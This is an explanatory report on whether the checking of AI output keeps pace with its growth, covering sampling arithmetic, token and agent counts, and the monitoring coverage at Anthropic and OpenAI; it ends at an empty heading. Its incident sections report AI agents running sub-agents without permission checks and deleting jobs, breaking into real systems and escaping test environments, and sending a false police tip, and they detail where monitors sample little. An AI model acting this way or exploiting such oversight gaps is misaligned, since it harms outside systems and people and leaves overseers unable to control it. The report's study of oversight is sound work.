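# Whether the checking of AI output keeps pace with its growth

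## What does it mean to measure oversight as a share of AI output?

Oversight of an AI system is the work of examining what the system does and stepping in where it goes wrong. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing the AI's work for errors. Understanding is hard to count, but reviews are easier because each one examines a particular output. A company can therefore report its oversight as a number of reviews, or as the fraction of its systems' output in a given period that its staff and tools reviewed. While production stays level, the two figures rise and fall together, but when production grows quickly, the number of reviews can rise while the fraction falls.

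An *output* is anything an AI system produces in real use, including replies to questions, code, and actions taken with tools, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Outputs are easy to tell apart when a chatbot answers questions one at a time. This is harder with an *agent*, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a browser and adjusting each step to the result of the one before. The record of one such run, or of one conversation, is its *transcript*. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines a transcript as containing the system's messages, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. It distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state the agent leaves behind in the world. An agent that books flights can end its transcript by reporting a successful booking when the database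 holds no reservation, and a reviewer who has only the transcript may never notice.

A *check* is one examination of one output, meant to find error or harm. The checker can be a fixed program, an AI model or a person. Programs are fast and cheap and give the same verdict every time, but they reject correct answers that take a form the programmer did not expect. An AI model can handle free text and open-ended tasks, but it costs more than a program, its verdict on the same output may change from one run to the next, and somebody has to compare its verdicts with human ones before relying on them. People are slow and expensive, but Anthropic uses their judgments as the standard for calibrating the models. In the guide's example, a coding agent has to repair a login page that lets users in with an empty password field. Programs try the empty password and scan the new code for security faults,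 while an AI model grades the code's quality against written criteria. A *monitor* is an AI model or classifier that reads another system's outputs and flags the suspicious ones.

Much checking takes place before release, when developers give a system a set of tasks, without real users, and grade the results. These tests catch many faults early but cover only part of the system's later behaviour. One reason is that an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives a more basic reason. Developers build agents to work across many uses without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, and testing long runs thoroughly costs more than most companies that use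 agents can afford. The paper concludes that someone or something has to assess the agent while it runs.

Checks on live use can also come after the event. This *offline monitoring* can detect harm but no longer prevent it. Only checks on live use, whether during or after the event, count towards the share of output checked. Nobody relies on the outputs of a test run, so doubling the size of a test suite increases the amount of checking but leaves the share unchanged.

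### How AI models came to do the checking

Researchers described oversight as a fraction years before chatbots came into wide use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) set out the problem of *scalable oversight*. A person might need hours to judge a cleaning robot's work properly and can't do that for every training example. The paper proposed giving a learning system its true reward on only a small fraction of its attempts (a random 10%, in one suggested experiment) and letting it find easier-to-obtain signals for the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used human feedback on less than 1% of an agent's interactions. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from video games and simulated robots and picked the better clip. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on its predictions, so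 people didn't have to judge the rest of the agent's behavior. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Chatbot developers adopted this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, typically using tens of thousands of human judgements. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a model instead of people to choose the less harmful of two replies. They wrote 16 short principles and gave the model one at random to judge each pair by. This produced 182,831 comparisons on harmlessness, which they combined with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness to train the model that scores replies. Crowdworkers then compared the finished assistants and rated those trained on AI judgements of harm as less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than those trained on human ones. People still wrote the principles and judged helpfulness,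 but no person labelled a reply as harmful or harmless for that training.

AI judgements cost much less than human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a comparison of AI feedback with human feedback, estimated the cost of an AI label at 6 cents and a human one at 67 cents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, puts the 2026 price of a human preference at a dollar or more and that of an AI preference at less than one cent. These prices are for short comparisons (the 2023 estimate assumed a prompt of 830 tokens, or word fragments). An agent's transcript can be many times longer, so the prices don't apply directly to checking agents.

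Still, cheaper checks could let oversight grow. If a check costs a hundredth of what it did, the same budget buys a hundred times as many. Bai and colleagues called their aim "scaling supervision", and hoped that AI help would let people concentrate on a small amount of high-quality oversight. Chan and colleagues give other reasons for hope in the case of AI research. Agents leave extensive logs, which make their work easier to audit than a person's. A company can also watch an agent continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with human staff.

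Cheaper AI increases output as well as checking, because the price of running a model falls both for the model that writes the code and for the one that reads it. Chan and colleagues account for both effects. They define *oversight demand* as how much oversight a process needs, *oversight capacity* as the ability to supply it, and the *oversight gap* as the demand minus the oversight that people and tools actually achieve. Cheaper AI checkers raise capacity, while automated researchers raise demand because they produce more experiments, code and decisions per hour that need review. Capacity also doesn't automatically become oversight. A company can leave good monitoring tools off to save money or time, and researchers whom AI has relieved of routine work may spend the free hours building faster instead of reviewing.

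Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the quantity of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. Research on scalable oversight has mostly prepared for work that is too difficult for people to judge, and they know of no literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the resulting condition "oversight saturation". When several agents work together, activity compounds with their number, and the people in charge drift into approving by reflex. This can happen well before any particular failure reveals it.

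The hope and the objection can both be true. Which one outweighs the other depends on how fast checking grows compared with AI output.

### The share checked and its rate of growth

Let *O* be the number of outputs produced in a period, and *E* the number of those outputs that at least one check examined. The *share checked* is

*s* = *E* / *O*

*Total oversight*, by contrast, is the number of checks made in the period, or the effort spent on them. If three monitors each check the same reply once, total oversight rises by three and *E* rises by one. In the examples below, each checked output gets one check, so the two numbers are equal.

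Suppose a company's AI systems produce 1 million outputs in one year and 20 million in a later year, and the company raises its checks from 100,000 to 400,000. The number of checks quadruples, but the share of outputs checked falls from 10% to 2% because output grows twentyfold. The number of unchecked outputs rises from 900,000 to 19.6 million. Keeping the share at 10% would take 2 million checks and still leave 18 million outputs unchecked, so the number of unchecked outputs can grow even when the share checked stays constant.

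The general rule follows from the definition. Taking logarithms gives ln *s* = ln *E* − ln *O*, and differentiating over time gives

growth rate of *s* = growth rate of *E* − growth rate of *O*

The share rises only if checks grow faster than output, and it falls if they grow more slowly. Subtracting output's growth rate from that of checks gives the share's growth rate exactly for continuously compounded rates, but only approximately for ordinary yearly percentages. For yearly percentages, dividing the growth factors gives the exact change. If checks rise by 50% while output rises by 100%, the share changes by a factor of 1.5/2 = 0.75, so it falls by a quarter, whereas subtraction would suggest a half. The share reaches its maximum of 100% when every output gets a check, and checks (*E*) must then grow as fast as output (*O*) to keep it there.

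Doubling times make the rule easy to apply. Let output double every 4 months and checks every 6 months. Output then goes through 1/4 of a doubling per month and checks through 1/6, and the difference is 1/12, so the share halves every 12 months. With the same starting point as before, three years look like this:

| Time | Outputs | Outputs checked | Share checked | Outputs unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
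| Start | 1 million | 100,000 | 10% | 900,000 |
| After 1 year | 8 million | 400,000 | 5% | 7.6 million |
| After 2 years | 64 million | 1.6 million | 2.5% | 62.4 million |
| After 3 years | 512 million | 6.4 million | 1.25% | 505.6 million |

The figures are invented, and the real growth rate of output has to be measured. But they show how a company could truthfully announce 64 times as many checks as three years earlier even though the share of output checked had fallen to an eighth of what it was. Which column a company or regulator needs depends on what the checks are for.

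The share of AI output that has been checked is hard to interpret without knowing its unit, and the checked output and the total must be measured in the same unit. Suppose an agent completes ten runs in a day, nine with 10 actions each and one with 910. A reviewer who reads only the long run has checked 10% of the runs and 91% of the actions.

The share also depends on whether it counts automated checks or human reading, and these two can move in opposite directions. Suppose that in the first year a monitor reads 500,000 of a million outputs and people read 10,000. In the second year output reaches 10 million, the monitor reads 9 million and people read 20,000. Both kinds of checking have increased in total, but the automated share has risen from 50% to 90% while the human share has fallen from 1% to 0.2%. A single figure combining both would be about 90% in the second year and would not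 show the fall in the human share. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of this kind inside the leading AI companies, where people review less than 0.01% of agent activity and automated monitors handle most of the rest.

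## How fast is AI output growing, and how should it be counted?

Whether the share of AI output that gets checked is rising or falling depends on how fast output grows, and AI companies publish only partial measures of that growth. Google and OpenAI report how many tokens their models process. OpenAI also reports ChatGPT's weekly users, and Anthropic reports how much of its new code AI wrote and how many agents it has at work. All these figures are self-reported, usually by executives speaking to investors or customers. They imply very different growth rates, partly because they count different things.

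### Tokens and users

Google reports the most regular series of token counts. Each quarter Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, tells investors how many tokens a minute pass through Google's model APIs, the connections through which other software uses its models. The figure for the third quarter of 2025 was 7 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads*. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology companies, quoted a figure of over 10 billion from the next call. In July 2026, Pichai reported about 22 billion, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier (Pichai 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). On 28 October 2026 he reported nearly 32 billion, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026).

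A growth factor converts into a doubling time by the formula

doubling time = time elapsed × ln 2 / ln(growth factor)

Applied to each quarter in turn, it gives:

| Quarter | Tokens per minute, Google's model APIs | Growth on the quarter before | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 7 billion | | |
| Q4 2025 | over 10 billion | 43% | 5.8 months |
| Q1 2026 | 16 billion | 60% | 4.4 months |
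| Q2 2026 | about 22 billion | 38% | 6.5 months |
| Q3 2026 | nearly 32 billion | 45% | 5.5 months |

Rounding accounts for some of the movement between quarters. For instance, Pichai put the latest rise at 40%, but the rounded totals give 45%. The whole year is a safer basis for estimating growth. The total rose from 7 to 32 billion, a factor of about 4.6, so it doubled about every five and a half months. Checks on these tokens would have had to double as quickly to keep the share checked constant.

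Growth may have been faster before that. Tunguz calculates that monthly volume rose 52-fold over the year to the end of 2025, from 8.3 trillion tokens in December 2024, doubling about every two months. If both his figures cover the same traffic, growth has slowed a great deal since.

The API figures also leave out Google's own products. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* gives the wider total, which was 980 trillion tokens a month in June 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion later that year. At 7 billion tokens a minute, the APIs processed about 300 trillion a month, roughly a quarter of Google's total at the time. A year later, at 32 billion a minute, they processed about 1.4 quadrillion a month, slightly more than the 1.3 quadrillion a month reported for all of Google's AI products in 2025.

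OpenAI's figures are sparser. At its developer conference in October 2025, the company said its API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute (OpenAI, 2025). *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) gives the keynote's figure for 2023 as 200 million. Willison was typing during the speech, so the number deserves some caution. If it is right, usage rose thirtyfold in about two years, doubling roughly every five months, which is close to Google's rate. Panto (2026), a software vendor's blog, has since put the figure at 15 billion, but this is weak evidence without a statement from OpenAI.

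User numbers grow more slowly. Willison's notes give ChatGPT 100 million weekly users in 2023, and Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion* lists 500 million at the end of March 2025, 700 million in August and 800 million in October. The count doubled every eight months over the two years and every nine months or so during 2025. Google's chat assistant, Gemini, went from 950 million monthly users in July 2026 to a billion in October, a rise of about 5% in a quarter when API tokens grew by at least 40%. User counts are a poor guide to output because the number of people is limited and someone who asks one question a week counts the same as someone who runs agents all day. They will probably become a worse guide as agents spread.

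Token counts have the opposite fault, because they can grow faster than the output anyone might want to check. The Decoder argues that they mostly measure computing effort, not use. One reason is that companies report tokens *processed*, which include the text a model reads as well as the text it writes. This matters most for agents, because at each step the model rereads the record of all the earlier steps. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript. After 100 steps the transcript is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 5 million tokens. Doubling the run to 200 steps doubles the transcript but quadruples the tokens processed, to about 20 million. If agents' runs are getting longer, part of the growth in Google's figure is rereading. Pichai's remarks don't give separate figures for tokens read and tokens written, so that part can't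 be removed from the series.

Limited supply also holds down the figures. Pichai told investors in July 2026 that Google was still "supply constrained". Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of the research organisation Epoch AI estimate that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it (summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, 2026). The measured growth therefore partly reflects how fast companies can install chips, and output could grow faster if the shortage eased.

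### Agents and code

Anthropic has published figures for agents in its own research and engineering. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, citing the company's September 2026 post, reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time that August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If the two figures cover the same agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds on average. Both figures are for a single month, so they don't give a growth rate yet, but Anthropic plans to publish such metrics regularly. Raj's *AI is now building AI* adds that Anthropic also intends to bring in outside evaluators to monitor key metrics, which would make the figures less dependent on the company's word.

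The same post allows a rough count of transcripts. Anthropic's offline monitoring flags about 100,000 a week, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) gives the rate as one to two per 1,000. The company's agents must therefore produce roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, or 220 to 440 million in a month like August. A billion decisions would then average only two to five per transcript, which is very few for agents doing research and engineering. Most transcripts may come from short subtasks that one agent hands to another, or the two monitoring systems may cover different sets of agents. Either way, the count of "runs" depends heavily on how a company decides where one run ends and the next begins.

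Growth can also be measured by how long agents work at a stretch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it may have fallen because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of users, and because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

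Extrapolating a doubling time from those three months would be a mistake. Duration is also an imperfect proxy for output, because a better model may finish the same job sooner and several agents can work on parts of it in parallel. The data do show a large and growing gap between typical and extreme runs. A 45-minute turn lasts as long as 60 median turns. The programme of OpenAI's developer conference advertises a session on a run of the company's coding agent, Codex, that lasted over 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. That is as long as some 80,000 median Claude Code turns.

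Use of coding agents has spread at the same time. In an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic (2026) reports that coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as in late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Output could also grow without better models. The longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases, without jumping at each one, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that existing models can handle more independence than users give them.

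Companies prefer to report AI-generated code as a percentage. Pichai (2024) told investors in October of that year that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the same figure, while The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gives a higher one.

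AI's share of code can understate growth in the volume of code, because a share can't exceed 100%. Suppose people keep writing a fixed amount *H* of code and AI writes a share *p* of the total. The total is then *H*/(1 − *p*), which is 5*H* at 80% and 10*H* at 90%, so the amount of code that needs review doubles while the share rises by an eighth. In reality people probably write less as AI writes more, in which case the same rise in share would mean a smaller rise in volume, or none. Counting merged code also leaves out the code an agent wrote and discarded, and the commands it ran along the way.

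Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February 2026. This share is even harder to convert into a volume of output, because work counts towards it only once Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Many tasks just below that threshold could cross it within a few months, and the share would then rise steeply without much more output.

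### Why the unit changes the answer

Suppose a company's systems produce 1,000 chat replies of 500 tokens each and one agent run of 2 million tokens, for a total of 2.5 million tokens. The agent takes 400 actions, three of which nobody can undo, and the replies involve no actions. A monitor that reads every reply but not the run has checked 99.9% of the outputs, 20% of the tokens and none of the actions. The last column shows the reverse case, in which the monitor reads only the run.

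| Unit | Total | Share checked: every reply, not the run | Share checked: the run, no replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items (a reply or a run) | 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Tokens | 2.5 million | 20% | 80% |
| Actions | 400 | 0% | 100% |
| Actions that nobody can undo | 3 | 0% | 100% |

The growth rate also depends on the unit. If the company produces twice as many replies and eight times as many runs the next year, items roughly double, from 1,001 to 2,008. Tokens grow by a factor of 6.8, from 2.5 million to 17 million, which means they double every 4.3 months. If the monitor still reads every reply and no runs, the share of items checked barely moves, from 99.9% to 99.6%, while the share of tokens checked falls from 20% to 6%. A company moving from chat to agents could report the share of items checked for years without noticing a problem.

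Companies sometimes count by item. Google says its Gemini models generated more than 1.5 billion advertising assets in the third quarter of 2026, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*. That is about 16 million a day. To count agent runs, a company needs to know which requests belong to the same run, and Anthropic has no reliable way to group the separate requests that customers send through its API into sessions. If the agent run above reached a provider as 400 separate requests, the provider would count 1,400 items instead of 1,001, and reading every reply would cover 71% of them.

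Counting tokens avoids having to decide where one run ends, and it comes closest to measuring how much a monitor has to read, so it suits questions of cost. But the number of tokens in an output has little to do with how much harm it can do. An agent may fill most of a long transcript with file contents and test logs, then delete a customer database with a command of a dozen tokens. A monitor that skipped only that command would have read more than 99.99% of the transcript.

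Counting actions gives that command the same weight as any other step. Anthropic counted actions in a study of its API customers, using a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. The company acknowledges that this method overrepresents agents that make many calls in a row, such as coding agents that repeatedly edit the same files. Nearly half the sample came from software engineering. Anthropic also examined each call in isolation, so it couldn't see how calls combine, and a series of harmless-looking steps can be harmful as a whole. Actions vary in size, since one call can run a script that changes thousands of files. Counting actions leaves out ordinary chat replies, including those that give bad advice.

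Counting only irreversible actions comes closest to measuring the harm that checks before an action are meant to prevent. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of calls, or about 8,000, were irreversible, and a typical example was an email to a customer. At that rate, a billion decisions would include 8 million irreversible ones, although research agents inside Anthropic may well behave differently from its customers' agents. The small share is attractive because a company could check 0.8% of actions far more carefully than it could check all of them.

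However, the 0.8% depends on how actions are classified. In Anthropic's study, Claude classified them using the context that came with each call. Privacy rules kept the company's staff from inspecting the underlying data, and they couldn't tell whether some actions, such as financial trades, were real or simulated. If a classifier wrongly labels a deletion as reversible, the deletion is neither checked nor counted, so the reported share of irreversible actions checked can still be 100%. The category also misses harm from reversible actions, such as an agent reading a password it should not have seen. The 0.8% comes from a period when coding dominated, and Anthropic expects agents at the extremes of risk and autonomy to become more common as they move into fields such as finance and customer service. Irreversible actions could therefore grow faster than the token counts suggest.

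## How much of what AI systems do is checked today?

AI companies publish less about how much output they check than about how much their systems produce. Anthropic has disclosed the most, but mainly about one part of its output, the work its own staff give to Claude agents. It described its offline monitoring of these agents in February, April and August 2026, and announced an extension on 31 August. It mostly gives sampling rates, which can differ a great deal from the share of actions a monitor reads.

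### Anthropic's own agents

According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.5 covered most of the staff's use of Claude Code in February. For more than 90% of employees, it checked at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands. A small minority had opted out, for example because they worked with user data that needed more privacy than the monitor could provide.

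The monitor read more than 10% of the actions, because each time it ran it also examined the earlier actions in the same run. How much more depends on the length of the run. Suppose the sampler picks each action with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the monitor then reads that action and everything before it. The monitor misses action *k* in a run of *n* actions only if the sampler skips that action and every later one, which has probability (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k* + 1). Averaging over the run gives

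average share of actions read = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*) / (*np*)

For 10%, and for two other rates that Anthropic has used since, the formula gives:

| Actions in the run | 10% sampled | 25% sampled | 0.2% sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 41% | 72% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 82% | 94% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 91% | 97% | 9.5% |

Anthropic's sampler may not work exactly like this, but in long runs, a monitor that samples a tenth of the actions should read most of them, while one that samples 0.2% should read very little.

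Much of the company's AI use lay outside this monitor in February. Staff were increasingly using a separate toolkit to run agents that worked without a person present. Some of these agents had their own monitors, but Anthropic had not yet set up those monitors to detect sabotage, as it had the Claude Code monitor. The company also didn't monitor any use of Claude Gov, a version for national security customers who work on classified networks.

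Engineers also reviewed code changes before merging them into the shared codebases, and a Claude model checked the changes for errors, security holes and mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its effect. The automated review mattered mostly for infrastructure code, because researchers merged their code less consistently. Claude Code usually asked the user before running a command outside an approved list, though most users had set it to accept code changes and simple commands automatically.

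Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on its new model Claude Mythos Preview reports that the company had two monitors by April, both built on Claude Opus 4.6. One read only what the agent wrote, including its "extended thinking", the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The other also read the prompt. An agent's prompt repeats the earlier record of the run, so the second monitor had far more to read, which probably explains why Anthropic sampled at a lower rate for it. The sampling rates also depended on the *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it as an agent.

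| Internal traffic | Monitor that read only what the agent wrote | Monitor that also read the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Most common agent scaffolds | All steps with extended thinking | 25% of steps in which the agent acted through a tool |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% of steps with extended thinking | 0.2% |
| All traffic | No general sample | A further 0.02% |
| Training runs and most evaluations | Not covered | Not covered |

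The second monitor also read everything the first one flagged. Anthropic says the 25% sample reached the majority of prompts from the most common scaffolds because most transcripts contain many actions, which fits the calculation above. The company monitored training runs with separate tools. It logged those runs and most of its evaluations, so staff could at least investigate them later.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August covers the period up to mid-July and has an appendix on internal monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's cybersecurity content, lists the same percentages as four months earlier, in April, but the monitor that reads prompts now uses a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. The post adds that roughly half of the tokens from agent scaffolds reached this monitor at some point. In April the company had reported a majority of prompts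 rather than a share of tokens, so we can't tell from the two figures whether coverage rose or fell.

One advantage of a fixed sampling rate is that checks grow in step with output, as long as the company pays for the extra monitoring. Human reading, which Anthropic reports as a number of transcripts, doesn't grow this way. An AI control researcher, whose job is to keep AI systems safe even if they misbehave, read about 20 transcripts a week in February and about 50 in both April and August.

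The number of flagged cases grew much faster than the number people read in full. The February monitor flagged about 10,000 cases a week, and another model then removed common false alarms and summarised the rest for the researcher. In September the company reported about 100,000 flagged transcripts a week. On these figures, people fully read about 0.2% of flagged cases in February and about 0.05% by late summer. The comparison is rough because the February monitor covered only Claude Code and may have counted single actions rather than transcripts.

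People read a much smaller share of all transcripts. If Anthropic's agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, as its September figures imply, then reading 50 means reading one in every 1 to 2 million. Pistillo and colleagues put human review at the leading companies below 0.01%, and this share is far lower, although engineers also read some of the agents' work in the course of their jobs.

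### What the monitors missed

One incident in the August report happened entirely outside the offline monitoring because, according to the blog post, Anthropic was not logging one employee's AI use. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents that worked without the usual permission checks, and one deleted many jobs. Staff learned of the sub-agents only because of the deletion.

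Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from running without permission checks. But offline monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters when the company wrote the report.

Evaluations were a larger gap in checking. Test runs don't normally count towards the share of output checked, but they should when their output reaches other people's computers. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test environment was meant to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

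According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic it sampled at 0.2%. On the assumptions used above, the monitor has a slightly under 10% chance of reading any part of a run of 50 tool calls in such traffic. Anthropic had applied its lowest sampling rate for tool-using agents to the traffic where its models did the most harm. The average share of traffic checked is reassuring only if harm is about as common in unchecked traffic as in checked traffic, and these incidents suggest that it was not.

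Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents running on its most capable models. It also built a classifier that watches evaluations as they run, blocks attempts to escape the test environment and alerts a person. It paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, then added a similar classifier to them.

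The post gives no sampling rates for the new monitoring and doesn't identify the uses that "most" leaves out. Extending a monitor that samples 0.2% would change the share checked much less than extending one that samples 25%.

The search for past incidents also shows how hard it is to establish what an organisation has checked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. To save time, it had used an AI agent to find these transcripts, and the agent missed some. Staff noticed the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

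Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other sources. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged, or 1.9% of the total. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The share checked could fairly be reported as either 100% or 1.9%, depending on whether the first scan counts as a check.

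Before this wider search became public, the office of US Rep. Casar had complained that Anthropic did not say which period, models and types of evaluation its 141,006 runs covered. It had also asked whether the company could now affirm that there were only three incidents. These were good questions, because a large number of checks proves little when outsiders don't know the total the company drew them from.

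Further cases came to light in October. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic found them by reviewing evaluation transcripts. In one case, a small model that was supposed to carry out example tasks on random web pages sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, whose system treated it as spam. This case doesn't necessarily contradict the September result, since Anthropic may regard such cases as less severe than a break-in.

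The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that these late discoveries weaken Anthropic's reasoning that its monitoring would probably reveal serious misbehavior by its models. He says the company didn't notice the three break-ins until an incident at OpenAI prompted it to look back. His objection is strong for evaluations and other traffic that Anthropic barely sampled, but weaker for the common coding agents, where monitors read about half of the tokens or more.

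### OpenAI's coverage

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after July 2026, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. For models at least as capable as its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it monitors every reinforcement learning training run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model has tools, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), which compares what the three companies had disclosed by 30 October.

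This is a stronger claim than Anthropic's, since it means OpenAI monitors 100% of runs for one class of models. It leaves open how closely OpenAI examines each run. The system has four layers. Probes read the model's internal activations, a second model reviews the conversation and the reasoning, and an investigating agent reconstructs suspicious cases. For sensitive work, OpenAI also compares the record with network logs. Some layers probably cost much more than others, and a run can count as monitored after only the first.

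Companies can also overstate the share of AI activity they check if they calculate it from the design of their monitoring system. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the previous version of OpenAI's system between 21 July and 11 August. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI intended to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults they found.

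### 133 million exchanges without a filter

Customers' conversations are checked differently from the work of internal agents. Anthropic says its generally released models come with classifiers that read inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited cyber activity. Similar classifiers guard against help with biological weapons. Such a classifier can read nearly every exchange, but it checks for only one kind of harm. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong dose for a medicine, the classifier won't block the reply. The share of conversations checked can therefore be close to 100% for biological weapons and close to zero for ordinary errors.

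Some harms, such as a hacking campaign spread over many requests that each look harmless, don't show up in a single exchange. Anthropic has caught several attacks only by comparing many requests over time, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, and it plans to keep the data from its most capable models for 30 days. Some customers have had agreements under which Anthropic keeps nothing, so it can't check their traffic afterwards.

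Coverage can fall to zero without anyone noticing, as it did on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Claude models and rate the answers, which the company uses for training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on any traffic through these platforms from May 2025, when the company first released models with them, until April 2026.

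About 50,000 people had access to the models, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors lacked screening that could have stopped even a modestly capable person with bad intentions. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so there was no list of suspicious exchanges to review later, and a reviewer who saw no flags couldn't tell whether the exchanges were clean or the flags hadn't been recorded. Anthropic's first *Risk Report*, published in February while the gap was still open, didn't consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has since revised its February rating for this kind of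 misuse from "very low" to "low".

After discovering the gap, Anthropic ran another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message that people had sent on the platforms during the eleven months, and asked it to flag harmful biological content. The results narrowed quickly:

| Stage | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Claude Sonnet 5 as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams, on the same systems | 757 |
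| From deliberate attempts by contractors to test the safeguards | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |

Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and a random sample of 30 from the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have been used for either good or harm. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, and meaningful help with a biological weapon would take weeks of sustained work.

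AI checks went from covering nothing to covering nearly everything, while the share read by humans stayed minute. The exact share is unknown because the 133 million are exchanges, each consisting of one message and its reply, while the 92 are transcripts, which can each contain many exchanges. If every transcript had contained a single exchange, staff would have read about one in 1.4 million. With 20 exchanges per transcript, there would have been 6.65 million transcripts, and staff would have read about one in 72,000.

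The automated figure comes from Sonnet 5's review of the messages people wrote, not the models' replies, though a request for dangerous information is good evidence of what the reply contained. The review also came up to eleven months late. Human reviewers read none of the ordinary transcripts that Sonnet 5 had passed as harmless. The reassuring result therefore depends on how rarely Sonnet 5 misses harmful content, which people could have tested by reading a random sample.

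Anthropic said the discovery implies "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", according to The Next Web. A coverage figure describes only the systems the company remembered to count.

### What outsiders can work out

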